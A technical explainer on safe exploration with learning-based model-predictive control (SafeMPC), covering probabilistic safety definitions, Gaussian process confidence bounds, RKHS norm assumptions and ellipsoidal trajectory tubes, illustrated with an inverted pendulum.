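# Safe exploration with learning-based model-predictive control: guarantees on predicted trajectories and the difficulty of high dimensions

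## The control problem and what "safe with high probability" means

Safe exploration is the problem of learning how a physical system behaves by acting on it, without causing damage. It comes up in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its decisions from the rewards or costs that follow them, and in control engineering, where the usual task is to keep a machine within fixed limits. A learning controller has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict, and on a real robot or vehicle, some of those actions cause damage.

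One approach to the problem is model-predictive control (MPC), which uses a model of the system to plan a finite sequence of inputs, applies the first, and plans again at the next step. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) introduced an MPC algorithm called SafeMPC. It learns the unknown part of the system from data and computes bounds on every state the system could reach under a plan. It adopts a new plan only if the plan leads back to a region where a known controller can keep the system safe. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) added a second way of computing the bounds and applied the method to a reinforcement-learning task. Both papers prove that, under stated assumptions, the system stays within its limits with high probability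 for as long as it runs. Several weaker claims sound similar, so the phrase needs to be read carefully.

### The system, its limits and a pendulum

The state x is a list of numbers that describes the system completely at one moment. The input u is the list of numbers that the controller chooses. Time runs in steps, and the next state follows from the present state and input by a rule f, which Koller and colleagues split in two:

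xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ) = h(xₜ, uₜ) + g(xₜ, uₜ)

The prior model h is what engineers know beforehand, such as textbook physics with roughly measured constants. The model error g is whatever h leaves out, and it is the only part that is learned. With p state variables and q control inputs, g takes d = p + q numbers, where d is the input dimension, and returns p numbers, one correction for each state variable. The rule f is deterministic, so the same state and input always lead to the same next state.

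The system also has constraints that require the state to stay in a set X and the input in a set U, each described by a list of linear inequalities. In Koller and colleagues' driving example, X could be a highway lane and U the physical limits on acceleration and steering angle.

Their test case is simpler, and it serves well as a running example: a pendulum that a motor at the pivot has to keep upright. Its state consists of the angle θ from the vertical and the angular velocity ω, and its input is the torque u, so d is 3. The equation of motion is

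m·l²·(dω/dt) = m·a·l·sin θ − η·ω + u

where m is the mass, l the length, a the acceleration of gravity and η a friction constant. Gravity pulls the pendulum over with a torque of m·a·l·sin θ, which grows as the pendulum leans. The motor has a limit. If it can supply at most half of m·a·l, it can hold the pendulum still up to the angle at which sin θ equals one half, which is 30 degrees. From rest at any larger angle no permitted torque can save it. If the pendulum is already moving outward, the point of no return comes earlier than 30 degrees.

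Now let the constraint set X allow leans of up to 45 degrees. A pendulum at rest at 40 degrees satisfies every constraint but is certain to violate one soon. A controller that only checks whether the current state is within limits will detect the problem too late to prevent it, so any useful notion of safety must also cover future states.

The model error matters just as much. Koller and colleagues used a linear approximation of the pendulum around the upright position as their prior model, without friction and with too small a mass. Here g consists of the missing friction, the curvature of the sine and the effect of the wrong mass. A lighter pendulum is easier to move, so h tends to overestimate what the motor can do. With a mass 20% too low, the linear model gives a critical angle of about 36 degrees in our example, while the true value is 30. A planner that relied on h alone would wrongly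 treat a pendulum at rest at 33 degrees as recoverable.

### Why learning requires exploration

A controller that only balances the pendulum near the vertical collects data only at small angles and with small torques. These data are enough to estimate g well in that region, but g remains uncertain at 25 degrees. Learning what the motor can do at 25 degrees requires leaning the pendulum that far before anyone is sure it will come back.

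Most learning algorithms do not account for the danger of unsafe actions during learning. Many try actions at random, which ensures that they eventually try everything, including the actions that wreck the machine. Others use optimism in the face of uncertainty, preferring actions whose results might be very good, which leads them to unfamiliar states. In a simulation, a fall only requires a reset. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Berkenkamp, 2019), a doctoral thesis that includes the SafeMPC work, distinguishes this danger from that of giving the learner the wrong objective, which would produce bad behaviour even with a perfect model. In safe exploration, the designers can state exactly what counts as unsafe, but they do not know which actions lead to it.

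Safe exploration requires some prior knowledge because, as Berkenkamp notes, without any assumption about the system the first input might already violate a constraint. Methods usually assume at least a controller, possibly a very poor one, that is known to be safe in some small region. Berkenkamp gives the example of a flying robot that begins by hovering. With the data it gathers there, it can move on to flying slowly enough to stop before any obstacle, and it flies fast only after it has learned more about its surroundings. SafeMPC likewise assumes a safe set and a backup controller for that set.

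### How MPC plans and what a Gaussian process returns

At each step, an MPC controller takes the current state and searches for the sequence of T inputs that gives the best predicted result over the next T steps. The search can enforce the constraints by discarding any sequence whose predicted states leave X or whose inputs leave U. The controller then applies only the first input of that sequence, measures the new state and repeats the search. Each new plan therefore starts from the pendulum's actual state, even if the pendulum has moved a little differently from the prediction.

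Replanning corrects small errors, but each plan still covers only a finite number of steps. A five-step plan can satisfy every constraint and end with the pendulum at rest at 40 degrees, even though the pendulum will violate a constraint after the plan ends. SafeMPC deals with this by requiring every plan to end inside the safe set.

The other weakness is the model. A plan for a lean of 25 degrees is worth as much as the prediction of what happens at 25 degrees, so the planner needs to know how far off that prediction could be. Koller and colleagues use a Gaussian process (GP) for this, a statistical model of an unknown function. For any input z = (x, u), whether or not the system has ever been there, a GP returns a mean, which is its best estimate of g at that point, and a standard deviation, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. It does so with a kernel k(z, z′), a function that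 says how strongly the values of g at two inputs are related. After n observations the formulas are

μₙ(z) = kₙ(z)ᵀ (Kₙ + λ²I)⁻¹ yₙ

σₙ²(z) = k(z, z) − kₙ(z)ᵀ (Kₙ + λ²I)⁻¹ kₙ(z)

The list yₙ contains the observed differences between the real next states and the predictions of h. Kₙ is the table of kernel values between all pairs of observed inputs, and kₙ(z) is the list of kernel values between z and each observed input. I is the identity matrix, and λ is the standard deviation of the measurement noise.

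A single observation shows how the formulas work. Suppose the kernel gives every point a variance of 1 before any data, the noise variance λ² is 0.01, and one reading found a difference of y. At a nearby input, with a kernel value of 0.9 to the observed one, the GP returns a mean of about 0.89·y and a standard deviation of about 0.45. At a distant input, with a kernel value of 0.1, the mean is about 0.1·y and the standard deviation 0.995, almost what it was before the reading. So the GP corrects the prior model where there are data and falls back on it, with wide error bars, where there are none. The standard deviation depends on where the readings lie and not on what they turned out to be. (That holds for a fixed kernel. Choosing the kernel is another matter.)

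For a system with several state variables, Koller and colleagues use a separate GP for each. To turn each GP's output into a bound, they take the interval within β standard deviations of the mean, where β is the confidence multiplier. Whether this interval contains g depends on the choice of β.

### Delta-safety and three claims that resemble it

Ideally every state would lie in X and every input in U at every step, with certainty. Koller and colleagues point out that noisy observations put this out of reach in general, unless the system simply stays with the backup controller and learns nothing further away. They relax the demand to a probability. Take a number δ between 0 and 1 and a start inside the safe set. The system is δ-safe under a controller if

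Pr[ for all t: xₜ ∈ X and uₜ ∈ U ] ≥ 1 − δ

The definition is strong mainly because "for all t" is inside the brackets, which makes the probability that of an entire infinite run without a violation. With δ = 0.01, the chance that a violation ever occurs is at most 1%, however long the machine runs.

Moving "for all t" outside the brackets gives a much weaker condition, the chance constraint used in much of the MPC literature. It requires only that the probability of a violation at each individual step be at most δ. If a controller is 99% safe at every step and the steps are independent, the probability that it completes 50 steps without a violation is 0.99⁵⁰, about 60%. Over 400 steps, which take 40 seconds at ten steps per second, the probability falls to 0.99⁴⁰⁰, which is under 2%.

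The steps of a real system are not independent, and dependence can move these figures either way. If all the failures fall in the same few runs, the chance of a clean 50-step run could be as high as 99%. If no run contains more than one failure, it is 50%, and for runs of 100 steps or more the per-step condition can hold even if every run contains a failure. An engineer can still build a joint guarantee from per-step ones by dividing the allowed failure probability among the steps. A 400-step run is safe with at least 99% probability if each step fails with a probability of at most 0.000025. For a run without end, the probability allowed for each step has to shrink over time so that the sum stays below δ.

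The standard formulation in reinforcement learning, the constrained Markov decision process, assigns a cost to constraint violations and limits the expected total cost. If each step outside the limits has a cost of 1 and the permitted expectation is 1 per run of 400 steps, a controller that breaks a limit exactly once in every run meets the condition, although it never completes a clean run. So does a controller that completes 399 out of 400 runs cleanly and spends the whole of the remaining run out of bounds. Koller and colleagues object that such a condition allows arbitrarily large and frequent violations, since it constrains only the mean of the cost distribution.

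I would not push that objection too far, one might reply, and there is something in the reply.

A strict enough budget on expected violations also limits the probability of any violation. If the expected number of violating steps in a run is at most 0.01, the probability of any violation is also at most 0.01, because every run with a violation contains at least one such step. This guarantee fails if the budget is looser or if a discount makes late violations count for less.

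A hundred failure-free runs, if they are independent repetitions of the same experiment, rule out only failure probabilities above about 3% at 95% confidence. Ruling out probabilities above 1% takes 299 such runs. The evidence is weaker for a learning controller, because it changes as it learns and its early runs are not repetitions of its later ones. Collecting this evidence also means taking the risk of failure first, whereas δ-safety is a claim about a controller before it has run.

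### What the probability ranges over

A probability needs something random, and the system itself has nothing random in it. A given controller from a given start produces one trajectory. The chance enters through the measurements. After each step the learner receives a noisy reading of the transition and adds it to the GP's data. (For planning, Koller and colleagues assume that the controller knows the current state exactly. They sketch an extension in which the planner starts from a set that contains the state.)

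If the whole learning process were repeated many times on the same pendulum, from the same start but with fresh noise, the different readings would produce different GP bounds. In most repetitions, the bounds would contain the true g wherever the planner relies on them, after every update, and no violation would then occur, provided the other assumptions hold. In at most a fraction δ of repetitions, the bounds would miss g somewhere. So δ limits the chance that the learned bounds are wrong, and therefore also the chance of a violation.

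The theorem guarantees nothing for the unlucky repetitions. Suppose a few misleading readings make the motor look stronger than it is at a lean of 25 degrees, so that the interval there excludes the true value. The controller accepts a way back that the motor is too weak to carry out, and the pendulum falls. If someone sets it upright again, it may well keep falling at the same place until new readings correct the interval, so one wrong bound can cause many failures. *Safe model-based learning for robot control*, a set of workshop slides (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2018), illustrates the cause with sample trajectories from a GP model: the transitions are correlated over time because the same unknown function governs every step. SafeMPC's probability of failure therefore can't be calculated as if the steps were independent.

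If a thousand robots each learn from their own readings with δ = 0.01, on average at most ten will have wrong bounds. If they all share a single learned model, there is at most a 1% chance that the bounds are wrong, but then they are wrong for every robot.

Berkenkamp contrasts two ways of interpreting GP bounds. In the Bayesian interpretation, g is a random draw from the GP, and the probability averages over possible systems. In the frequentist interpretation, g is fixed, and an adversary could even have chosen it, as long as its complexity stays below an assumed limit. The SafeMPC proof can use the frequentist interpretation, which is more reassuring for someone controlling one particular system, such as a pendulum. But δ then does not account for the possibility that the assumed limit is too low or that the backup controller does not work as claimed. If either assumption fails, the real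 chance of a violation could be far above δ.

Gusts of wind would make the next state random even if f were known perfectly, and no amount of data would remove that randomness. Berkenkamp's thesis gives a bound on such disturbances that holds for all time steps at once, but the bound grows slowly with time, so over an endless run it would eventually exceed any fixed safe region. The main safety analysis in the thesis omits this noise.

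### Where the problem came from

Control engineers dealt with imperfect models long before they began learning models from data. In robust control, they represent their uncertainty as a fixed set of possible models and design a controller that works for every model in the set. Robust MPC applies the same idea to plans, requiring each plan to satisfy the constraints under every disturbance the engineers have allowed for. The drawback is that the set never shrinks, so the controller stays as conservative as it was at the start.

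Learning-based MPC tries to do better by using data from the running system. According to Berkenkamp, Aswani and colleagues (2013) computed regions around the trajectories of a known linear model, wide enough to cover every disturbance in a set the designers had fixed in advance. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) also worked around a linear model but used sampling to approximate the model errors, and arrived at a similar idea of a safe set at the same time as Koller and colleagues. Other groups used GPs in MPC with chance constraints for mobile robots and miniature race cars. Koller and colleagues grant that this often worked well in practice, but object that these methods approximate how uncertainty grows over several steps without accounting for the approximation error, and so give no theoretical guarantee for the real system.

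Researchers in reinforcement learning also worked on this problem. Hans and colleagues already assumed a backup policy in 2008. In 2012 Moldovan and Abbeel considered a finite number of states and a known model but unknown constraints. They limited the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state over an infinite horizon, which is similar to δ-safety. For continuous systems with learned models, Akametalu and colleagues in 2014 combined GPs with a computation of the states from which a safe policy exists, and Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues in 2017 used stability theory to certify a region in which a learned policy is safe. SafeMPC combined the GP bounds from this research with planning from robust MPC. Its bounds are wide where measurements are scarce and can narrow as more are collected, so the controller can become less cautious.

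## How far a learned model can be trusted

A Gaussian process returns a standard deviation at every input, but its formulas do not ensure that its real errors are of that size. SafeMPC's proof needs a firm link between the two, and that link is its first premise. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|gⱼ(z) − μₙ,ⱼ(z)| ≤ β · σₙ,ⱼ(z)

for every input z, every state variable j and every number of observations n. Here μₙ,ⱼ and σₙ,ⱼ are the mean and standard deviation from the formulas above, for the GP that models state variable j. If the premise holds, the planner can treat β standard deviations as a hard limit on the model's error.

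Data alone cannot establish the premise, because an arbitrary function can take any value between two measured inputs. Koller and colleagues therefore assume that the complexity of g, measured with the kernel, is at most a known number B.

### Complexity as the kernel measures it

The assumption says first that g is a weighted sum of kernel functions,

g(z) = α₁·k(z, z₁) + α₂·k(z, z₂) + …

For the usual kernels, each term is a bump centred on one input. The functions that one can build in this way, including the limits of longer and longer sums, form the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of the kernel. Each of them has a norm, which for a finite sum is

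‖g‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ·αⱼ·k(zᵢ, zⱼ)

and the assumption says, second, that ‖g‖ ≤ B.

The bound B on the norm of g limits both its size and its steepness, as an example with two inputs shows. Suppose the kernel has a variance of 1 and its value between the two inputs is 0.9, so that they count as close together. The smallest norm of a function that equals 1 at both inputs is 1.03. For a function that equals 1 at one input and −1 at the other, the smallest norm is 4.47, because producing such a steep drop takes two bumps of heights 10 and −10, which nearly cancel. With B = 2, g cannot exceed 2 in absolute value anywhere, and its values at these two inputs cannot differ by more than 0.9.

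The squared-exponential kernel is a common choice for smooth functions, but its RKHS contains no linear functions other than zero. This matters for the pendulum, since a wrong mass in the prior model produces an error proportional to the torque. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (Jagdt, Menn and colleagues, 2026), which runs SafeMPC with a faster approximation of the GP, adds a linear kernel to the squared-exponential one for this reason. Koller and colleagues used a linear kernel together with a Matérn kernel, which allows for rougher functions.

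### The confidence multiplier, term by term

Given B, Koller and colleagues take β from a lemma in earlier work by Berkenkamp and colleagues:

β = B + 4λ·√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

The first term covers the error that would remain if the readings had no noise. With a kernel variance of 1, the GP has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before the first reading, but g can be as large as B, so β must be at least B. Data without noise can lower this multiplier. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) gives a bound in which it is √(‖g‖² − ‖s‖²), where s is the simplest function through the data. If ‖g‖ is 2 and ‖s‖ is 1.9, the multiplier falls from 2 to 0.62, because the data account for most of the complexity that g is allowed to have.

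The second term covers the noise, and its size depends on λ. The lemma requires the noise to be sub-Gaussian, meaning that large errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution with standard deviation λ. The term depends on the probability δ only through a logarithm, so making the risk much smaller increases the term only slightly.

The remaining quantity, γ, is the information gain, the most that n readings could reveal about g. For a single GP it is the largest value, over all ways of placing n readings, of

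½ · ln det(I + Kₙ/λ²)

where Kₙ is again the table of kernel values between the inputs. With a noise level of 0.05, one reading is worth ½·ln(1 + 1/0.0025), about 3.0. A second reading at the same input adds only 0.35, whereas a reading at an input with a kernel value near zero adds another 3.0. The multiplier has to grow with γ because readings in many unrelated places give noise many separate chances to mislead the mean. Finding the exact maximum is computationally intractable in general, though a greedy search comes within a known margin of it. For many common kernels γ grows more slowly than the number of readings, but how fast it grows also depends on the input dimension.

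As an example, take B = 2, λ = 0.05, γ = 30 and δ = 0.05. A γ of 30 corresponds to about ten readings at unrelated inputs. The root is √34, about 5.8, and four times the noise level is 0.2, so

β ≈ 2 + 0.2 · 5.8 ≈ 3.2

Lowering δ to 0.001, a fifty-fold reduction in risk, raises β by less than 0.1. Doubling γ raises β to 3.6, and doubling B raises it to 5.2. At least in this formula, the guarantee depends mostly on B, which is the hardest of the three to know.

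### Why the bound has to hold at every input

An ordinary confidence interval applies to a single prediction at an input chosen beforehand. A planner chooses inputs based on their predicted results, so it tends to select ones where the model overestimates how good the results will be.

Suppose that the model's errors in a hundred regions are independent and that each region's interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value. The chance that all hundred do so is 0.95¹⁰⁰, about 0.6%. In two or three regions, on average, the model will overestimate the motor's strength by more than the interval allows. A planner tasked with leaning the pendulum as far as possible is quite likely to pick one of these regions. If a bound holds at all inputs jointly, there is no such region, except with probability δ.

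The phrase "after every number of observations" addresses a similar problem in the data. Each reading influences where the controller goes next, so the inputs are not a fixed sample, and noise in early readings affects which later readings are taken. The bounds allow for this. In the version that Jagdt and colleagues prove, the next input may depend on everything measured so far, as long as the noise in the next reading is still sub-Gaussian given that history.

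For SafeMPC, Koller and colleagues (2019) assume only that the bound holds at a finite number of inputs per time step, enough for the steps of one plan. They note that the lemma guarantees more than this. When the controller updates its model only between episodes, as in their reinforcement-learning task, the bound must cover all the inputs planned during an episode.

How much the weaker assumption helps depends on whether the probability is Bayesian or frequentist. In the Bayesian interpretation, the value of g at any chosen input has a known normal distribution given the data so far, even if a planner chose the input after studying the data, so one can divide δ among the predictions. In the frequentist interpretation, a planner that has seen the noisy data can choose exactly the inputs where the noise caused the largest errors, so dividing δ among a few inputs is not enough. The guarantee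 then relies on the lemma's joint bound over all inputs.

### Bounds fixed in advance and bounds computed from the data

Since γ is a maximum over all possible sets of n readings, an engineer can calculate it before the machine has moved. Jagdt and colleagues include in this class the bound that Chowdhury and Gopalan published in 2017, in work on choosing repeatedly among options with unknown rewards. The drawback is that β reflects the most varied data the controller could have collected, even if the controller has always stayed near the upright position.

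The alternative is to use the readings actually taken. For an ordinary GP, Jagdt and colleagues give

β = B + (R/s) · √(2·ln(1/δ) + ln det(I + K/s²))

where R is the sub-Gaussian limit on the real noise, s is the noise level entered in the GP's formulas, and K holds the kernel values between the inputs visited so far. The proof splits the model's error into a part due to noise and a part that would remain without it. An inequality that holds for all numbers of readings at once limits the first part, and B times the standard deviation limits the second. Jagdt and colleagues also point to the bounds of Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021) as an example of what a controller can refine while it runs.

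β can be much larger when it is fixed in advance than when it is computed from the actual data. For thirty readings at the same input, with R = s = 0.05, B = 2 and δ = 0.05, the formula based on the actual data gives a β of 5.9. If thirty unrelated inputs were available, a bound fixed in advance would have to allow for readings at all of them, and the same formula would give 15.6. Both versions still need B, a limit on the noise and the right kernel.

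These values are well above 3.2, partly because of the amount of information and partly because the factor in front of the root is larger. In Koller and colleagues' formula that factor is 4λ, which is 0.2 at a noise level of 0.05. In Jagdt and colleagues' formula it is R/s, which is 1 whenever the GP uses the true noise level. For the worked example, where the readings have an information of 30, Jagdt and colleagues' formula gives about 10.1.

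The larger figure appears to be the right one for a GP computed with the real noise variance. A simple test is a system with only one possible input, which the controller has measured a hundred times with a noise level of 0.05. The GP's standard deviation there is about 0.005, and noise alone typically makes the mean wrong by about the same amount. With B = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula with 4λ gives a β of 0.71. An interval of 0.71 standard deviations on either side misses the true value nearly half the time, when it should miss at most 5% of the time. The formula with 4λ holds if the GP is given a noise level of at least about 0.36, whatever the real noise, but the GP's standard deviations are then larger.

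The safety theorem still holds after this correction, because it requires only that the premise be true for some β. But an engineer who takes β from the shorter formula and σ from the usual GP equations may get intervals that are too narrow. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula of the same type with √2 in place of 4, which would give only 2.4 in the worked example.

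A guarantee for the whole system must also cover the model's error in every state variable. Koller and colleagues treat the index of the state variable as one more input, so a single failure probability δ covers all of them. Jagdt and colleagues bound each variable separately and add up the risks. For a pendulum, with two state variables and δ = 0.05 for each, their guarantee for the whole system is 90%.

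### The multiplier in SafeMPC's experiments

Koller and colleagues set β to 2 in their experiments instead of computing it, reasoning that the theoretical value "can be conservative". They did this for the pendulum and, in the 2019 paper, for a cart that balances a pole. They were following the earlier paper by Berkenkamp and colleagues.

With the noise, information and δ of the worked example, a multiplier of 2 would be valid under Koller and colleagues' formula only for B up to about 0.8. It would not be valid for any B under the formula of Jagdt and colleagues, because the noise term alone is 2.45 before the first reading when δ = 0.05 and the GP uses the true noise level. The theorem therefore did not cover the experiments as Koller and colleagues ran them.

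Under the Bayesian interpretation, the choice of two standard deviations is easier to justify but still inadequate. These intervals contain the true value in about 95% of single predictions. A four-step plan for the pendulum relies on eight predictions, one for each state variable at each step, and if these were independent, all eight intervals would hold in about 69% of plans. These probabilities are too low to support a guarantee for a whole run of hundreds of replanned steps.

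The runs may still have been safe. The theoretical β has to work for the worst function with a norm of at most B, and the model error of a real pendulum is unlikely to be that function, so two standard deviations may have been ample. But then the evidence for safety comes from watching the runs, and the theorem was supposed to make that kind of evidence unnecessary.

Jagdt and colleagues later ran SafeMPC on a simulated pendulum with a computed multiplier and B = 20, so β was above 20. This value is not directly comparable with 2, because the meanings of B and σ depend on the kernel. The controller could still explore, but the measurement noise was very low and the prior model's mass was wrong by less than 1%.

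### When the kernel is wrong

The kernel's most important setting is its length-scale, the distance over which values of g remain strongly related. The bounds assume that the kernel's settings are correct, but in practice engineers usually fit them to data by maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability of the observed readings under the GP.

A length-scale that is too long shrinks the intervals when B should increase. In the earlier example of two inputs with a kernel value of 0.9, making the length-scale of a squared-exponential kernel about 3.2 times longer raises the kernel value to 0.99. A reading at one input, with a noise variance of 0.01, then reduces the standard deviation at the other to 0.17 instead of 0.45. But a function that goes from 1 to −1 between the two inputs now needs a norm of at least 14.1 instead of 4.5, so an engineer who leaves B unchanged gets a false bound.

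This mistake is easy to make in safe exploration, because the first data come from the region where the system behaves most simply. The pendulum's prior model replaces sin θ with θ, and the difference between the two is about 124 times as large at 25 degrees as at 5 degrees. With any realistic noise, readings from within 5 degrees of the vertical hardly show the curvature, and the fit can favour a kernel under which g is almost linear. The intervals would then be too narrow at the larger angles that the controller is about to try.

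The proofs also treat the kernel as given, so they do not cover choosing it from the same readings used to compute the bound. Capone and colleagues set aside ten readings for fitting the kernel before their simulations begin. Jagdt and colleagues fit the kernel and the noise level to readings from the safe set and keep both fixed during exploration. Fitting the kernel beforehand prevents later readings from changing it, but a kernel fitted to ten points, or to points from one small region, can still be wrong elsewhere.

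Flexible kernels do not remove the difficulty. Capone and colleagues note that engineers who know little about a system often use universal kernels, which can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. But if g is not in the RKHS, ever closer approximations need ever larger norms, and no finite B bounds them all. Capone and colleagues also cite several techniques for handling a misspecified kernel, including error bounds for GPs with unknown settings. Their own theorem, for a method without a backup controller, still assumes the right kernel and a known B for every state variable.

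### Where a value for B could come from

Engineers can rarely derive B from physical knowledge. They may know the range of the pendulum's mass or friction, but the RKHS norm depends on the kernel and has no direct physical meaning. Wenzel and colleagues write that reasonable prior knowledge does not generally give an upper bound on the norm.

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) examines the same problem in safe Bayesian optimisation. This method looks for the best settings of a machine, such as the gains of a controller, by trying one setting after another, and uses GP bounds to avoid settings that might cause damage. Wenzel and colleagues cite an extensive earlier discussion of how users in practice replace the missing bound with heuristics, which invalidate all the safety guarantees. A fixed β of 2 is one such heuristic.

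Finite data alone give only a lower bound on B. One can compute the norm of the simplest function through the readings, and the norm of g is at least as large. It could be far larger if g has a narrow peak between the readings. The computed norm never falls as readings are added, and methods for estimating B from data try to predict the value at which it will stop rising.

Early attempts relied on this rise with little theory behind it. According to Wenzel and colleagues, one heuristic assumed that the norm approaches its limit exponentially. Jagdt and colleagues list further work on the problem by Tokmak and co-authors from 2024 and 2025, some of it on safe optimisation and safe exploration. Yet in 2026 Wenzel and colleagues, who include Tokmak, write that they know of no earlier method that is both reliable and well founded.

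Their own method relies on a theorem about how fast the computed norm converges. It samples g on increasingly dense sets of points and measures the density by h, the largest distance from any place in the region to the nearest sample. If g is somewhat smoother than membership of the RKHS requires, the norm of the part of g that the samples miss shrinks at least as fast as a power of h. One can then fit the curve c − c′·hᵇ to the squared norms and take √c as the estimate of g's norm.

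Suppose the squared norms are 3, 3.5 and 3.75 as h falls from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25. The gap to 4 halves each time, so the fitted limit is 4 and the estimate of B is 2. The data alone show only that the norm is at least √3.75, or about 1.94, and the remaining 0.06 rests on the assumption that the gap keeps halving.

A second version of the method aims at an upper bound. It measures how much the fitted function changes from each set of points to the next, fits a rate of decay to these changes, and sums all the remaining changes as a geometric series. This is more cautious, but the rate comes from a least-squares line, which runs through the measured changes rather than above them. The result is therefore an estimate of an upper bound and could be too low.

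Several assumptions replace a known B. The function must have the extra smoothness, although its exact degree can be unknown. The kernel must belong to a class that includes the Matérn kernels but not the squared-exponential one, for which the necessary theory does not yet exist. The samples must also be dense enough for the pattern to have settled, because a peak narrower than the finest spacing would not show up in the computed norms. Wenzel and colleagues argue that a function outside the RKHS is easy to detect because its norms grow without limit. With a finite number of samples, though, slow unbounded growth may look much like slow convergence.

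The method's most serious requirement for safe exploration is noise-free and safe access to the function. Wenzel and colleagues consider tasks such as replacing an MPC controller with a faster approximation, where a computer can evaluate the original controller at any state without moving a machine. A robot with unknown dynamics lacks this access. To estimate B over the whole operating region, it would have to visit the states that the bound is supposed to show are safe. Jagdt and colleagues likewise obtained their B = 20 offline from noise-free samples of the model error, which are easy to produce for a simulated pendulum. With a good simulator, one could do the same for a real machine if one also assumes that the real model error is no more complex than the simulated one.

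Another option is to avoid the RKHS norm by combining kernels with a limit on how fast g can change, its Lipschitz constant. Wenzel and colleagues mention such methods, but object that engineers have to work out the bounds case by case and lose much of the theory of kernel methods. Finite data cannot prove an upper limit on the slope either. But a slope has a physical meaning, which can help engineers calculate a limit. Within 45 degrees of the vertical, for instance, the slope of sin θ differs from that of the straight line in the prior model by at most 0.29. An engineer who knows the range of the mass, length and friction can therefore calculate a limit for the pendulum without taking readings at angles where it might fall.

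## From one-step bounds to a tube around the whole trajectory

A GP interval bounds the model error g at one state and one input. That is enough for the first step of a plan, because the present state and the input are both known. But the next state is known only to within an interval, so the second prediction has to start from a set of states. The planner then needs a bound on g over the whole set and must also compute how the prior model h stretches or shrinks the set.

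Suppose the pendulum leans at 20 degrees, and the prediction for the next step leaves its angle uncertain by ±0.01 radians and its angular velocity by ±0.05 radians per second. Gravity accelerates the pendulum more at the far end of this range than at the near end, so the range would widen at the following step even if h were perfect. The GP's standard deviation σ may also be larger at the far end, where the controller has fewer data.

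SafeMPC computes a trajectory tube, a sequence of sets that, with the stated probability, contains the system's state at every step of a plan. Koller and colleagues build the tube by repeating a calculation that takes a set containing the current state and returns a set containing the next one. The exact set of possible next states has no simple description, so they enclose it in an ellipsoid at every step.

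### One step of the calculation

An ellipsoid with centre x̄ and shape matrix Q is the set

E(x̄, Q) = { x : (x − x̄)ᵀ Q⁻¹ (x − x̄) ≤ 1 }

The square roots of Q's eigenvalues are the lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes. For the pendulum, the set is an ellipse in the plane of angle and angular velocity. Ellipsoids are convenient because a linear map turns one ellipsoid into another, and checking one against a linear constraint takes only a short formula. Every point x in the ellipsoid satisfies vᵀx ≤ b if vᵀx̄ + √(vᵀQv) ≤ b, where x̄ is the centre and the square root measures how far the ellipsoid extends from it towards the constraint.

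Given an ellipsoid and an input u, the 2018 version of SafeMPC first replaces h with a linear approximation around the centre x̄, h(x̄, u) + A(x − x̄), where A contains the partial derivatives of h with respect to the state variables. It also replaces g with a constant, the GP's mean μ(x̄, u) at the centre. Under this simplified model, the centre moves to h(x̄, u) + μ(x̄, u) and the shape matrix Q becomes AQAᵀ.

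The simplified model is wrong by a limited amount. For state variable j, the error is at most

dⱼ = β·σⱼ(x̄, u) + L·r + ½·Cⱼ·r²

where r is the largest distance from the centre to any point of the ellipsoid. The term with β is the GP interval at the centre. The term L·r covers the change in g between the centre and the edge, with L the Lipschitz constant of g, an upper limit on its slope. The last term covers the curvature of h, where Cⱼ limits how fast its slope changes. If h is linear, as in the pendulum experiments, this term is zero. The present state is known exactly at the start of a plan, so r is zero and only the GP interval remains.

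The distance r is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of Q. Both SafeMPC papers instead give "the largest eigenvalue of Q⁻¹", which appears to be a misprint. For an ellipse with half-axes of 0.1 and 0.01, r is 0.1, but the largest eigenvalue of Q⁻¹ is 10,000. The papers' general description of this distance, a few pages earlier, includes the square root.

The errors d₁ to d_p form a box, which SafeMPC encloses in an ellipsoid so that it can add the errors to the mapped ellipsoid. A suitable shape matrix is p·diag(d₁², …, d_p²), where p is the number of state variables. At a corner of the box, each variable contributes 1/p to the sum that defines the ellipsoid, so the corner lies on the surface. The papers print √p·diag(d₁, …, d_p), without the squares. This can't be right, because whether the ellipsoid contains the box then depends on the units. For a box with half-widths of 0.1 radians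 and 0.1 radians per second, the printed formula gives half-axes of about 0.38, far larger than necessary. In degrees, the same box has half-widths of 5.7, and the formula gives half-axes of about 2.8, too small to contain it. The proof needs only an ellipsoid that contains the box, so it holds with the corrected matrix.

The next state is the sum of a point in the mapped ellipsoid and a point in the error ellipsoid. The set of all such sums is generally not an ellipsoid, but for two ellipsoids with shape matrices Q₁ and Q₂ it lies inside the one with shape matrix

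(1 + 1/c)·Q₁ + (1 + c)·Q₂

for any c > 0. Koller and colleagues choose c = √(tr Q₁ / tr Q₂), which makes the sum of the squared half-axes as small as possible. (The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.) The result is the set from which the next step starts.

These enclosures are exact with one state variable. With more, they are larger than the sets they enclose, and the excess grows with the number of state variables. With two, the ellipse around the box has 1.57 times the box's area. The sum of two thin ellipses at right angles, each with half-axes of 1 and 0.1, extends 1.1 from its centre along each axis, while the enclosing ellipse extends 1.42.

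The distance r introduces another kind of slack, because using it replaces the ellipsoid with a ball. In the pendulum example, the first step leaves an ellipse with half-axes of 0.014 radians and 0.071 radians per second, so r is 0.071. With L = 0.5 for both variables, the second step adds 0.035 radians to the uncertainty in the angle, which is 2.5 times the uncertainty after the first step. Most of this increase comes from measuring radians and radians per second on the same scale, so choosing units that make the ellipse closer to a circle would reduce it.

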